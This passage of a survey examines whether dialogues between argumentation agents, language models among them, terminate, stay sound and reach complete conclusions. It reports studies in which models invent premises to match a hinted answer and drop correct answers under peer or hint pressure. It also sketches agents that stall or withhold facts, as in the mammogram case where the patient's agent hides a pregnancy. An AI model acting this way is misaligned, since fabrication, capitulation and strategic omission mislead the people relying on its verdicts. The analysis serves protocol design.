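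The system then derives each agent's program from the workflow, a step called *projection*. An agent's program keeps only the messages that the agent sends or receives and the actions that it performs. Decisions need extra messages. Suppose A tosses a coin in each round and B performs some step in each round, until A's coin comes up tails. B cannot tell when to stop, because only A sees the tosses. Projection therefore makes the agent that owns each decision announce it to every other agent that takes part in what may follow, and those agents wait for the announcement before they continue.

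A workflow is well-typed if the sender and receiver of each message agree on its format. Bollig and colleagues prove that the local programs projection derives from such a workflow are deadlock-free, meaning that every partial execution can be extended to a complete one. A companion theorem shows that the programs' complete executions match those of the original workflow once the announcements are deleted. A computer has checked every step of both proofs in the language Lean.

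The guarantee covers only message passing. It depends on the type of a model's output, not its content. It assumes that every loop ends, and it does not show that a call to a model will return. In one of the paper's examples, two models read the same patient notes, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a round limit. This workflow would still be deadlock-free if both models picked their verdicts at random.

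Workflows written by language models can coordinate agents correctly and still produce wrong results, as a small experiment shows. Bollig and colleagues asked models to write workflows that split the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x) among three calculator agents and returned 0 for the whole expression if the denominator was zero. All ten workflows written by GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, passed the automatic checks at the first attempt and ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four set only the fraction to zero and returned −10.

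### Deciding which move a sentence makes

If participants write freely, the system must classify their sentences as moves before it can apply the protocol's rules. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a platform on which people and models debate under Prakken's rules for persuasion. A language model labels each sentence as one of six moves: *claim*, *why* (a demand for reasons), *since* (giving reasons), *question* (a neutral request for the other side's view), *concede* or *retract*. The label determines which replies are allowed. After *why* φ, the other side may give reasons for φ, but after *question* φ it may only claim φ, claim the opposite or retract. A mislabelled sentence can therefore make a legal reply look illegal, or an illegal reply look legal.

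Robinson and colleagues tested three models as classifiers on 60 sentences that people had labelled. The models labelled roughly two-thirds of the sentences correctly, with a macro-F1 of about 0.60 to 0.62. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases the model finds, and macro-F1 is the average over the six moves.) Much of the difficulty came from the moves *why* and *question*. Without the *why* sentences, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.76 to 0.78. The test is small, and newer models may well do better, but they won't remove the ambiguity of a sentence like "How do we know they're opening the dam?", which can be either a challenge or a request for information.

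The labels also determine who wins. A debate ends when one side concedes the other's initial claim or retracts its own, and a participating model judges for itself whether it has done either. Crowdworkers found all nine model configurations more persuasive than any of the 13 human debaters, but under the formal rules a human ranked first and humans took five of the top ten places. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' arguments are more polished than they are logically strong. They also acknowledge that models may differ in their willingness to concede, which the formal ranking would then partly measure.

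Agents can avoid the classification problem by choosing a move explicitly, for example by calling an "assert" tool with separate fields for the claim and the premises. If moves are public commitments, the agent's choice settles which move it made. Human participants could use a form with the same fields. Agents and people must still fill in the fields correctly.

### Premises that nobody states

In an example from Black and Hunter, a man tells his wife that she needs an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. He leaves out the rule connecting rain with umbrellas because he expects her to supply it. An argument with unstated premises is called an *enthymeme*. The remark about the sluices is also an enthymeme, and the agent could mean either that a release will flood the bridge because the river is already high or that any release would flood it.

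Black and Hunter's 2008 system gives each agent, besides its beliefs, a set of statements it considers common knowledge with the other agent. The sender leaves out any premise in its set, and the recipient adds premises from its own set until the claim follows. This can go wrong when the sets differ. Suppose the sender's full argument for α uses β, γ and the rule β ∧ γ → α, and it leaves out the rule. If the recipient's set contains only the simpler rule β → α, the recipient will add that rule and reconstruct a different argument.

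A recipient makes a *quiz* move only when it finds no way to complete an argument, and the sender must then repeat the argument with one more premise. At worst this continues until the sender has stated the argument in full. Black and Hunter prove that dialogues between two agents who follow a fixed strategy terminate and are sound and complete. But under this strategy, a recipient that completes the argument wrongly still agrees, and an agreement on the topic ends the dialogue as a success. The completeness result guarantees that the agents will agree on an argument for the topic if their combined beliefs contain one, but it does not guarantee that both will have the same argument in mind. This system looks for arguments without testing them against defeaters. In a system that does test them, an agent that misunderstands an argument may attack a premise the argument never relied on.

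Xydis, Hampson and colleagues (2022), in *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*, add moves for resolving such cases. In their example, Alice has found a job and says she can afford to eat out. Bob objects that she owes money, and she replies that she has made a deal with her creditors. Her reply seems to settle the objection until Bob asks what she thought he meant. She was thinking of her bills, but he meant the money she has to repay Kate that day. The added moves let a participant ask what the other meant by an argument or assumed about one, and then confirm or correct the answer.

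Xydis and colleagues state that if the participants are honest and make every available move, the status of each move matches the status of the corresponding argument. They leave out the technical details for lack of space. Their benchmark is narrower than the pooled benchmark because it contains only what the participants revealed during the dialogue.

The honesty condition raises the problem of private rules again, because a participant has to report truthfully what it meant. When a language model answers such a question, readers cannot tell from the transcript whether the missing premise lay behind the original sentence or the model has just invented it. This matters less if moves are public commitments, because the completed argument is recorded and the model has to defend it. A designer could also require agents to state every premise from the start, but messages would be longer and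 a model might invent a premise to fill a required field, which is a problem for soundness.

### From sentences to formulas

Even a complete argument needs to be translated into logic before a program can compute what defeats it, because defeat depends on exact formulas. Researchers call this translation *autoformalization*. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) gives the same reason for the wider interest in it, which is that theorem provers and similar tools are reliable but need precise input.

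A well-formed translation can still be wrong. Suppose the bridge floods if the river is just below it and the dam releases water. If a model omits the river condition and writes *release* → *flood*, the result is still a legal rule in Black and Hunter's logic. But the agent with the dam report could now build the flood argument alone, and news that the river had fallen would no longer defeat it. Two agents may also choose different symbols for the same statement. If one writes *open* about a bridge and the other writes ¬*passable*, the program will miss the conflict, because it only detects conflicts between a literal and its exact negation.

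Simple checks do not catch such errors reliably. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) examines the usual tests of whether a formal mathematical statement keeps the meaning of its source: whether it passes a type checker, how closely its text matches a reference translation, and whether a prover can prove it. All three performed worse than the paper's own method, which probes the statement's consequences.

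A second model is not yet a dependable checker either. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. The models had to match the phrases in each pair and label whether the formal version was faithful to the original. The best, GPT-6 Astra, reached an F1 of 47.8% at finding defects. When a pair had two or more defects, it found all of them only 4.5% of the time. These statements depend heavily on context, so they are probably harder to check than a single rule about a bridge. The test did not measure how often models produce bad translations or whether they recognise that one argument attacks another.

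### What a gate can enforce

Suppose a designer runs Black and Hunter's protocol through a gate like Sikaroudi's, and two language models fill in their claims and premises as formulas. The program behind the gate sees only the record of the dialogue:

| Requirement | Can the gate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The agents take turns | Yes, from the order of moves |
| The claim is in the query store, or would change the dialectical tree | Yes, from the public stores |
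| Nobody has made the same assertion before | Yes, from earlier moves |
| The premises are consistent, and the claim follows from them and from no smaller set | Yes, by running the logic |
| The formulas mean what the model's sentences mean | No, this takes a judgment that current models often get wrong |
| The agent believes its premises | No, its beliefs are private |
| The agent closes only when it has nothing to add | No, for the same reason |

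The gate ensures that the moves have the correct form and order, including the step from premises to claim. If an agent asserts that the operator has cancelled the dam release, the gate can check that the assertion is relevant, new and made in turn, but not whether any report of a cancellation exists.

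## Whether the dialogue ends

A dialogue can go on forever even if a program rejects every illegal move, because the agents may never run out of legal ones. Black and Hunter prove that every dialogue in their system terminates with a matched close if both agents follow the exhaustive strategy.

### Why honest agents run out of moves

The proof runs as follows:

1. Under the exhaustive strategy, an agent asserts only arguments that it can build from its own belief base and the other agent's commitment store.
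2. Both stores start empty, and only assertions add to them. The first assertion can therefore publish only beliefs from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, and by induction so can every later one.
3. Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ is finite, so it yields finitely many arguments. An agent opens an argument inquiry only on a rule it holds, and there are finitely many of those too.
4. The protocol bans repeated assertions and repeated openings, so the agents eventually have none left. The strategy then makes both of them close.

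Step 1 assumes that the agents are honest. An agent that makes up premises can go beyond Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, so it may never run out of arguments. For example, in an argument inquiry with *pain* in the query store, an agent could assert *pain* at preference level 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Each assertion would count as new because the level is part of the belief, so the dialogue could continue forever without breaking the protocol's rules.

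### Ending eventually and ending in usable time

Counting the moves gives a limit on the length of a dialogue, which the proof does not. Suppose the agents make A assertions and O openings, including the first move. Each of the O dialogues ends with two closes. Every other close comes directly before an assertion or an opening, since a second close would have ended the dialogue. The total is therefore at most 2A + 4O − 1 moves. The mammogram dialogue has five assertions and three openings, so its limit is 21 moves, and it takes 17.

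The number of assertions can be very large. Suppose 20 stages lead from a fact to a conclusion, and each stage offers a choice of two routes with two rules each. An agent with this knowledge has only 81 beliefs but 2²⁰ arguments for the conclusion, which is more than a million. The protocol in the 2009 paper bans only exact repeats, so agents following the exhaustive strategy would assert them all, which would take at least 12 days at one move a second. Under the stricter rule in Black's thesis, each assertion in an argument inquiry must add a belief to the public record. That limits the same dialogue to 485 moves, or about eight minutes.

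Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, had already asked whether termination depends on the kind of agents that take part. They described agents by their attitudes, meaning the test a claim must pass before an agent will assert or accept it. A 2003 version added the "careful" attitude:

| Test | Attitude when asserting | Attitude when accepting |
|---|---|---|
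| There is an argument for the claim | Confident | Credulous |
| There is an argument for it and no stronger argument against it | Careful | Cautious |
| There is an argument for it that survives all attacks | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

In *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) show that their inquiry protocol terminates for every combination of attitudes. The limit on how long a dialogue can take is proportional to the number of beliefs for their inquiry protocols. If the only rule ensuring termination were that a dialogue stops when an agent repeats itself, the limit would grow exponentially, because agents can assert sets of beliefs and 30 beliefs form about a billion sets.

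These results assume some honesty. Even a confident agent needs an argument from its own beliefs and the other's commitments to assert something, so none of the attitudes describes an agent that makes things up. If the first agent happens to start with the wrong rule, the dialogue can also end quickly without a proof that the two could have built together.

Attitudes matter more for the amount of computation each move requires. In full propositional logic, an agent looking for an argument must find a consistent set of beliefs that entails the claim, and testing a single set may require checking every assignment of true and false to the statements involved. With 30 beliefs about 30 basic statements, a brute-force search could take 2³⁰ × 2³⁰ checks, or about 10¹⁸. Parsons and colleagues prove that deciding whether an argument exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists believe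 that the hardest problems in this class would stay hard even for a machine that could instantly answer every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Deciding whether some other argument contradicts one of an argument's premises is just as hard. Thoughtful and skeptical agents have to do this as well, so they need more computation per move than confident and credulous ones.

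These are worst cases, and a simpler logical language reduces the work. In Black and Hunter's logic, an agent can quickly check whether a given set of beliefs yields a claim by applying its rules forwards, though it may still have a million arguments to consider. A language model can produce an argument in seconds because it doesn't search exhaustively, but this also makes its decision to close the dialogue weak evidence that it has nothing left to contribute.

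### How a dialogue between language models could go on forever

A language model has no fixed list of premises to exhaust. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a problem about how far the cost of a house exceeded the buyer's budget. Claude correctly answered $9,500. A reviewing model then asked whether a hint of 11,403 meant a setup fee was missing, and Claude assumed one to reach that figure. The proof requires agents to run out of arguments, and an agent that can supply a premise whenever it needs one will not, though this example doesn't show that models will argue without end.

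The ban on repetition is also easy to evade. A program that compares formulas will treat *sluices_open* as new even if the agent has already asserted *release*. A designer could prevent this by fixing the vocabulary in advance. Suppose it has ten basic statements and their negations, rules have at most two premises, and the designer assigns every fact and rule a single preference level. This allows only 20 possible facts and 4,200 possible rules, including pointless ones. With the assertion rule from Black's thesis, no legal dialogue could exceed about 25,000 moves, even if both agents lied throughout. Termination, unlike soundness, therefore doesn't depend on honesty. However, agents could not raise anything the vocabulary leaves out, such as an unforeseen fire in the tunnel, and the longest dialogue would still take nearly three days at ten seconds a move.

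Agents may also refuse to finish. Under Black and Hunter's rules, an agent can keep the dialogue open only by making another legal assertion or opening, or by staying silent on its turn. In the game that Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra designed for consultations between experts, a dialogue ends only when all participants consent, so any one of them can keep it open. Deadlock freedom does not prevent this, because it ensures only that the agents can finish.

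An agent can avoid conceding by giving every objection the same answer. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2013) takes an example of this stonewalling from earlier work on uncooperative dialogue. In the evacuation example, an agent might insist that the bridge is open. When told that the river is high, it replies that since the bridge is open, either the river is lower than reported or its level doesn't matter. When told that the dam is about to release water, it gives the same reply about the dam. A ban on exact repetition doesn't stop the agent, because each reply names a new objection and is therefore formally new.

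When both sides stonewall, the dialogue may end through "dialectical fatigue", in which one side gives up. Language models don't tire, but they can still give in. When Chang and Geng added a confident wrong hint to 500 school mathematics problems, the accuracy of six models fell by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. Some of the models worked out the right answer and then replaced it with the hinted one. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a quarrel between models could end because the side with the better evidence gave in.

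Honest agents can get stuck too. In another example from Baroni and colleagues, Brian leaves his office after dark, switches off the light and forgets his phone. The building's people locator infers from the phone that he is inside, so the lighting system turns the light on. The camera then detects that the room is empty, so the system turns the light off. The camera doesn't work in the dark, so the locator relies on the phone again, and the cycle repeats. Every component follows its rules and reports what it detects. The loop is possible because the components' actions change the evidence, whereas Black assumes that belief bases stay fixed during a dialogue. That assumption fails for language-model agents that look things up or take actions while they talk.

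A protocol that lets agents withdraw statements creates a similar risk. Baroni and colleagues describe three traders who each make an offer, receive a better one, withdraw their own offer to accept it, and find that the better one has been withdrawn as well. They then make their original offers again, and the cycle repeats forever. Black and Hunter avoid this by never removing anything from a commitment store, so an agent that realises it was wrong can only add a counterargument.

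### What a limit on turns costs

An obvious way to guarantee that a dialogue ends, whatever the agents do, is to stop it after a fixed number of moves. But the proofs of soundness and completeness don't apply to a dialogue that the limit cuts short. Completeness depends on the agents having nothing left to assert or open when they close the dialogue, and a limit can stop them while they still have relevant moves to make.

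The mammogram dialogue shows how much this can matter. If a limit stops it at some point and the program computes the outcome from the commitment stores as they stand, the result depends on where the limit falls:

| Limit | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 moves | Nothing | Neither agent has asserted an argument for a mammogram |
| 7 to 12 moves | The argument for a mammogram | The surgeon's agent has not yet asserted the argument from pregnancy |
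| 13 moves or more | Nothing | The argument from pregnancy defeats the argument for a mammogram |

A dialogue limited to ten moves would thus return an argument for giving a pregnant patient a mammogram, even though the agents together hold the beliefs that defeat it. This violates soundness, because the pooled benchmark rejects the dialogue's conclusion. In an argument inquiry, a move limit threatens only completeness, because the agents' combined beliefs still support every argument they have built.

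A limit also gives a dishonest agent a reason to stall. An agent that wanted the mammogram to go ahead could use up the remaining moves once the argument for it was on record. The designer can reduce the harm by recording whether a dialogue ended with a matched close or at the limit, and by returning no conclusion if it ended at the limit. An agent could then still prevent a result by stalling, but it could not use stalling to get the result it wanted.

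### A stopping time based on shrinking disagreement

RAudit, Chang and Geng's auditing protocol, stops when the agents agree rather than when they have nothing left to say. In its multi-agent form, two models argue for competing answers while a moderator scores their reasoning without knowing the right answer. Each round, the agents assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the moderator measures their disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the agents' averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies, and it is zero when the agents assign identical probabilities. The discussion stops once the divergence has stayed below a threshold ε for a set number of rounds.

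Let D₀ be the initial divergence and Dₜ the divergence after t rounds. Chang and Geng assume that, whatever has happened so far, the expected divergence after the next round is at most κ times the current one, for some constant κ below 1. The expected value of Dₜ is then at most κᵗD₀, which falls to ε after

t = log(D₀/ε) / log(1/κ)

rounds. The time needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so a stricter threshold costs few extra rounds.

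Suppose one agent gives a 90% probability that the bridge will be passable and the other gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each agent's own entropy is about 0.469 bits, so D₀ is about 0.531 bits. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, the number of rounds depends heavily on κ:

| κ | Rounds until expected divergence is below 0.01 bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
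| 0.9 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 396 |
| 1 | No limit |

These figures are for the expected divergence, so a particular discussion may take longer. At κ = 0.7, round 20 is the first for which the proof guarantees at least a 95% chance that the divergence is below the threshold.

The result therefore depends on the assumption that disagreement shrinks. Chang and Geng argue that agents converge as they cite the same evidence and as the moderator makes the exchange less adversarial. They report a κ of about 0.7 on a set of causal reasoning problems, and the condition held in every round in 94% of runs. This gives the assumption some support, but each run shows only the divergence that occurred, not its expected value. The experiments also limited runs to five rounds. In the bridge example, κ = 0.7 would leave an expected divergence of up to 0.09 bits after five rounds, nine times the threshold, so the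 limit could easily end the discussion before the agents converged.

Chang and Geng also report that their experiments converged within two iterations on average. But the main tests, on mathematics and causal reasoning, used a single agent, whose divergence from itself is always zero, so stopping quickly in those tests does not show whether disagreement between agents shrinks.

Chang and Geng acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the evidence is contradictory or insufficient, or when the agents make correlated errors. Contradictory or incomplete evidence is a common reason to hold an inquiry. In such cases, the protocol relies on its round limit to end the dialogue. If the reasoning scores well but the agents still disagree, the protocol lists the disputed answers, the missing evidence and a question that could settle the matter, instead of returning an answer. This is a better use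 of a round limit than computing a verdict from an unfinished dialogue.

Even when the assumption holds, the four agents in the evacuation case could agree on the wrong town. If they start with the same probabilities, their divergence is zero from the first round. RAudit treats growing agreement as suspect when the agents cite less and less of the same evidence, but these agents could all cite the seven facts they share. The moderator might mark them down for ignoring alternatives, but it could not tell from their arguments that one of them had a report about the dam.

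## Whether the conclusion follows from what the agents hold

The four agents who agree on West City show that a dialogue can end promptly with an answer that their own evidence rules out. Soundness excludes such outcomes. An argument inquiry is sound if every argument it returns can be built from the agents' pooled beliefs, and this is guaranteed if the agents are honest. A warrant inquiry is sound if any root argument it returns is undefeated in the tree built from all their beliefs. This requires the agents to be honest and to voice every relevant objection.

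### Building arguments from honest assertions

To prove that argument inquiries are sound, Black and Hunter first note that honest agents' commitment stores contain only elements of Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, a fact their termination proof also uses. They add that adding beliefs to a set never removes any of the arguments it yields. This holds because whether premises are consistent, minimal and sufficient for a claim depends on those premises alone.

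An argument inquiry returns only arguments built from the two stores. Everything in the stores is also in the pool, so these arguments can all be built from the pool too, which completes the proof.

The proof uses only the part of the strategy that forbids agents from asserting what they cannot build, so the result still holds if they leave things out.

### Why verdicts need every objection

Adding a belief cannot destroy an argument, but it can change the verdict on that argument by supplying a defeater, and a further belief can change the verdict back by supplying a defeater of that defeater. To prove that warrant inquiries are sound, Black and Hunter therefore have to show that the tree the agents build is identical to the tree with the same root built from their pooled beliefs.

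Every branch of the agents' tree appears in the pooled tree, because every argument in the branch can be built from the pool, and the restrictions on a branch, such as the ban on repeating an argument, concern only the arguments in it. This half of the proof requires only that the agents are honest.

The other half shows that every branch of the pooled tree appears in the agents' tree. It works down from the root, which the two trees share. Suppose the agents' tree contains the branch as far as some argument A, and the next argument in the pooled tree is a defeater B. There are two cases:

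- **One agent can build B alone.** Asserting B would change the tree, so the assertion is legal, and an agent following the exhaustive strategy does not close while it has a legal assertion to make. Since the dialogue has ended, B must already be in the tree.
- **Neither agent can build B alone.** One of them holds the rule that leads to B's claim. That claim contradicts something that follows from the stores, so the agent may open an argument inquiry on the rule, and the strategy makes it do so before it closes. Argument inquiries are complete, so this one returns B, which means that B's premises are in the stores.

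The same procedure marks both trees, so the root has the same status in each. In the second case, the soundness of a warrant inquiry depends on the completeness of the argument inquiries inside it. If one of those inquiries misses an argument, the agents can therefore endorse a conclusion they should have rejected.

### A mammogram for a pregnant patient

Changing one move of the mammogram dialogue is enough to produce this failure. The first 11 moves stay the same. By then, the argument for a mammogram is on record, and the surgeon's agent has just opened an inquiry on the rule that a pregnant patient should not have one. At move 12, the patient's agent closes when it should assert *preg*.

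| Move | Agent | Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Patient's | Closes the argument inquiry | It withholds *preg*, and closing is always legal |
| 13 | Surgeon's | Closes the argument inquiry | It cannot use its rule without *preg*; matched close |
| 14 | Patient's | Closes the warrant inquiry | Nothing it can assert would change the tree |
| 15 | Surgeon's | Closes the warrant inquiry | It has already opened inquiries on both its rules; matched close |

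The stores now contain *pain*, *nonCyc* and the rule that together support a mammogram. That argument is the only one in the tree and nothing defeats it, so the dialogue returns it. It fails under the pooled benchmark, because the five beliefs together include the pregnancy and the rule that makes it a reason against a mammogram. Every move was legal, every assertion was honest, and the dialogue ended with a matched close, two moves earlier than the original. Both argument inquiries are still sound, but the warrant inquiry is not.

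The patient's agent cannot repair the omission by returning to the exhaustive strategy at move 14. The surgeon's agent named its rule about pregnancy to open an inquiry but did not assert it, so the rule is not in its commitment store. Asserting *preg* alone would leave the tree unchanged, which makes the assertion illegal in a warrant inquiry, and neither agent may open a second inquiry on the same rule. The result is the same whether the patient's agent hid the pregnancy or overlooked it in a long medical record.

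### What the benchmark takes for granted

Even if the agents disclose everything, a sound dialogue reproduces any errors in their beliefs, and Black and Hunter concede that the pooled benchmark is ideal only if the agents are equally expert. Suppose a consultant's agent has a correct rule at preference level 2, a student's agent has a misremembered rule with the opposite conclusion at level 1, the more preferred level, and both rules apply to facts at level 1. Pooling takes these levels as given, so the student's argument defeats the consultant's. If nothing defeats the student's argument in turn, the soundness theorem guarantees that the dialogue will not return the consultant's argument.

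### Whether a language model has a belief base

Both soundness proofs compare what an agent asserts with a fixed set of beliefs. The set can be inconsistent, but whether a belief is in it can't change during the dialogue or depend on how anyone asks about it.

Language models often fall short of this. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, but the copies still disagreed on 1,048 questions. For 1,040 of these, the researchers asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any other answer, and 37% of the answers changed. The rate would probably be lower on questions where the copies had agreed, and it varies between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

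The wording of the request matters too. Hao and colleagues gave the model a fixed earlier answer to difficult science questions from another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, and asked it again. It changed 8.8% of its answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Even without an earlier answer, identical requests produced different answers in 22.4% of the pairs compared.

Black and Hunter's proof does not cover a premise that an agent holds 70% of the time. It therefore would not apply to a model described instead by the probability it assigns to each answer, though those probabilities might be fairly stable.

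A model may also assert a premise for which it has no basis. Suppose nothing in the patient's record shows whether her pain is cyclical. When the surgeon's agent opens its inquiry on *pain* ∧ *nonCyc* → *mam*, it puts *nonCyc* in the query store, which is in effect a public list of the premises the agents are looking for. If the patient's agent then asserts *nonCyc* as a plausible guess, it completes the argument for a mammogram. The pool does not yield that argument, so the guess makes even the argument inquiry unsound. In Chang and Geng's example, Claude invented a premise in this way when it assumed a setup fee to reach a hinted total.

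A designer could avoid part of the problem by defining an agent's belief base as the documents it receives, such as the patient's record, and rejecting any asserted fact that does not appear in them. The theorem would then apply to a definite set of facts. The belief base would still lack the rules that the model supplies from its training, such as the one connecting a dam release with a flooded bridge, unless the designer wrote those down too.

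### How other agents change a model's answers

Hao and colleagues also measured how agents respond to their peers' answers. For each of the 3,277 answers that an agent had kept after reconsidering, they showed the agent its four peers' answers but not their reasons. The agent switched to a peer's answer in 960 cases (29.3%). Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

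When the agents also saw their peers' reasoning, another 487 answers changed to a peer's answer. This time, 166 switches went from correct to wrong and 146 from wrong to correct. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote after the agents exchanged reasoning was right 77.35% of the time, the same as a vote after each agent had reconsidered alone, but the exchange used 57% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

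An agent can change its answer after listening to others without breaching Black and Hunter's strategy, which lets it build arguments from premises that the other agent has asserted. It breaches the strategy if it asserts a claim for which it has no argument. The peers who showed only their answers had offered no premises, so an agent that switched to their answer had learned that they disagreed with it but had gained no argument.

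In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined what happens inside a model when it gives in to its peers. They used questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", and kept only those that the model answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned the intermediate premise, in this case Spain.

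As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou used a technique called the Jacobian lens to translate its internal activity into the words it was poised to produce. They recorded how often the original premise ranked among the top 100 candidates, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated premise. A score near 0 means that the lens found no trace of the original premise, and a score near 1 means that it almost always found one. The scores below are for agents that gave in:

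| Model | Agents that gave in | Score with earlier answer visible | Score with earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The percentages are for agents that could see their earlier answer. The models were fairly small, so the rates may not hold for the best current ones.

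In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer often still represented the premise behind their own original answer. Ni and Zou found that these agents also represented the premise behind their peers' answer. They do not call the original premise a belief. Strengthening the model's internal representation of that premise restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma. There are at least three candidates for a model's belief base: what it answers alone, what it answers in a group, and what it represents internally. These can differ on a simple fact that the model knows.

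A dialogue between two agents may be less vulnerable to this pressure, because a single peer swayed at most 10% of agents. Spelling out the reasoning helped only in some cases. Depending on the model, 0% to 24% of agents gave in when three peers named the right country but the wrong capital, and 8% to 97% gave in when the peers named the wrong country and its actual capital. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conform more to a wrong consensus within their own group and less to one from another group.

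Black and Hunter's commitment stores offer some protection, because an agent that gives in to the others cannot erase what it has already asserted. The risk is greater when an agent hears the others before recording its own evidence. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it, the share of agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. This suggests that designers should have agents record their evidence independently before the discussion and keep those records visible during it. However, the result comes from one small model and concerns whole answers, not individual premises.

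### Verdicts that are correct relative to the record

A designer could restore soundness by counting whatever a model asserts as one of its beliefs. The commitment stores would then lie within the pool by definition, but the theorem would no longer connect the conclusion with anything the model knew beforehand. A weaker property holds even if the agents are dishonest or their beliefs change, namely that the verdict is the one that the statements on the public record support.

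In Black and Hunter's system, this property is trivial because a program computes the outcome directly from the stores. Fan and Toni (2014) prove a more substantial version in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*. In their system, two agents build arguments piece by piece, and a check on the resulting structure decides whether the claim succeeds. The theorem shows that a claim passing the check is also acceptable by standards that argumentation theorists defined independently of dialogue.

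The agents put forward rules, assumptions and *contraries*. An assumption is a statement that an argument may rely on unless someone establishes its contrary. For example, if an agent assumes that a bridge is open, the contrary might be that the bridge has flooded. An argument that it has flooded would attack every argument that relies on the assumption.

The proof has four stages:

1. Collect every rule, assumption and contrary that the agents have uttered. Fan and Toni call this the framework drawn from the dialogue.
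2. Arrange the utterances in a *debate tree*, in which each node belongs to an imaginary proponent or opponent of the claim. Either agent may contribute to either side, as suits an inquiry.
3. Check that the agents have used each recorded piece wherever the rules allow it, that the proponent's side has an answer to every complete opposing argument, and that the proponent's side does not rely on any assumption that it attacks when the opponent relies on it.
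4. Show that a tree that passes these checks corresponds to an *abstract dispute tree*, a structure from earlier research on a single reasoner. Existing theorems about dispute trees then establish that the claim is acceptable in the framework.

Fan and Toni call a dialogue "exhaustive" if it satisfies the first check in stage 3. This condition is much weaker than following Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy, because it concerns only material already uttered in the dialogue. An agent may pass at any time, even if it has something to add but prefers not to disclose it, and it may utter rules it has made up. Fan and Toni leave completeness for future work.

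The theorem has several versions because there are several standards of acceptability. A set of assumptions is *admissible* if it does not attack itself and attacks every set that attacks it. Under the more cautious *grounded* standard, an assumption is acceptable only if one can defend it without taking sides in an unresolved conflict. If the record contains only the assumptions "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed", each the contrary of the other, each is admissible on its own but neither is grounded. An overseer who learns only that a claim "succeeded" therefore can't tell whether the contrary claim would have succeeded too.

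*Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) gives a similar example about a university employee called Victor. The data imply that he is a researcher and also that he is a teaching assistant, but the university's rules don't allow him to be both. A proponent can successfully defend either claim, so the dialogue shows only that Victor is possibly a researcher. Ho and Schlobach prove that their dialogue model is sound and complete with respect to such standards, and they extend it to conflicts that involve more than two statements.

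In an example that Fan and Toni take from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, the result depends heavily on what the record contains. Two jurors assume that a boy has not been proven guilty. Testimony from either of two witnesses would prove his guilt if that witness were believable. The jurors dismiss the first witness because the second contradicts the first, and they dismiss the second because of poor eyesight. The claim that the boy is innocent meets every standard in the paper.

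Contradiction by a witness with poor eyesight is arguably a weak reason to disbelieve anyone. Suppose the jurors had instead said that the first witness is not believable if the second contradicts the first *and the second is believable*. The second witness's poor eyesight would then remove the only objection to the first. The first witness's testimony would prove the boy guilty, and the claim of innocence would fail. The theorem applies to the rules as the jurors stated them, so it cannot show which rule they should have adopted.

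### Models that argue and programs that decide

Language models can be used with the same division of labor. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a model construct an argumentation framework, then apply formal reasoning to it to reach a decision. They test this approach on claim verification, or judging whether a claim is true. Because the framework is explicit, a person can see which arguments led to the decision and contest them.

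When a fixed procedure computes the verdict from the record, a model that wavers or defers to the majority can affect the verdict only by changing the record. If the model invents a premise, the procedure will treat it like any other. Someone who disputes the verdict can at least point to the exact statement they reject and have the program recalculate the result without it.

An omission is harder to contest. In the 15-move mammogram dialogue, a doctor could examine all three beliefs behind the verdict and find nothing wrong. The doctor would have to notice in the transcript that the surgeon's agent opened an inquiry about pregnancy and the patient's agent closed it without asserting anything. The patient's agent would have made the same move if the patient were not pregnant or if it had no information either way.

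## Whether everything relevant comes out

A dialogue is complete if everything relevant that follows from the agents' pooled beliefs comes out in it. The 15-move mammogram dialogue is incomplete because its second inquiry closed without the argument from pregnancy.

### The completeness proof

Black and Hunter prove completeness for argument inquiries roughly as follows:

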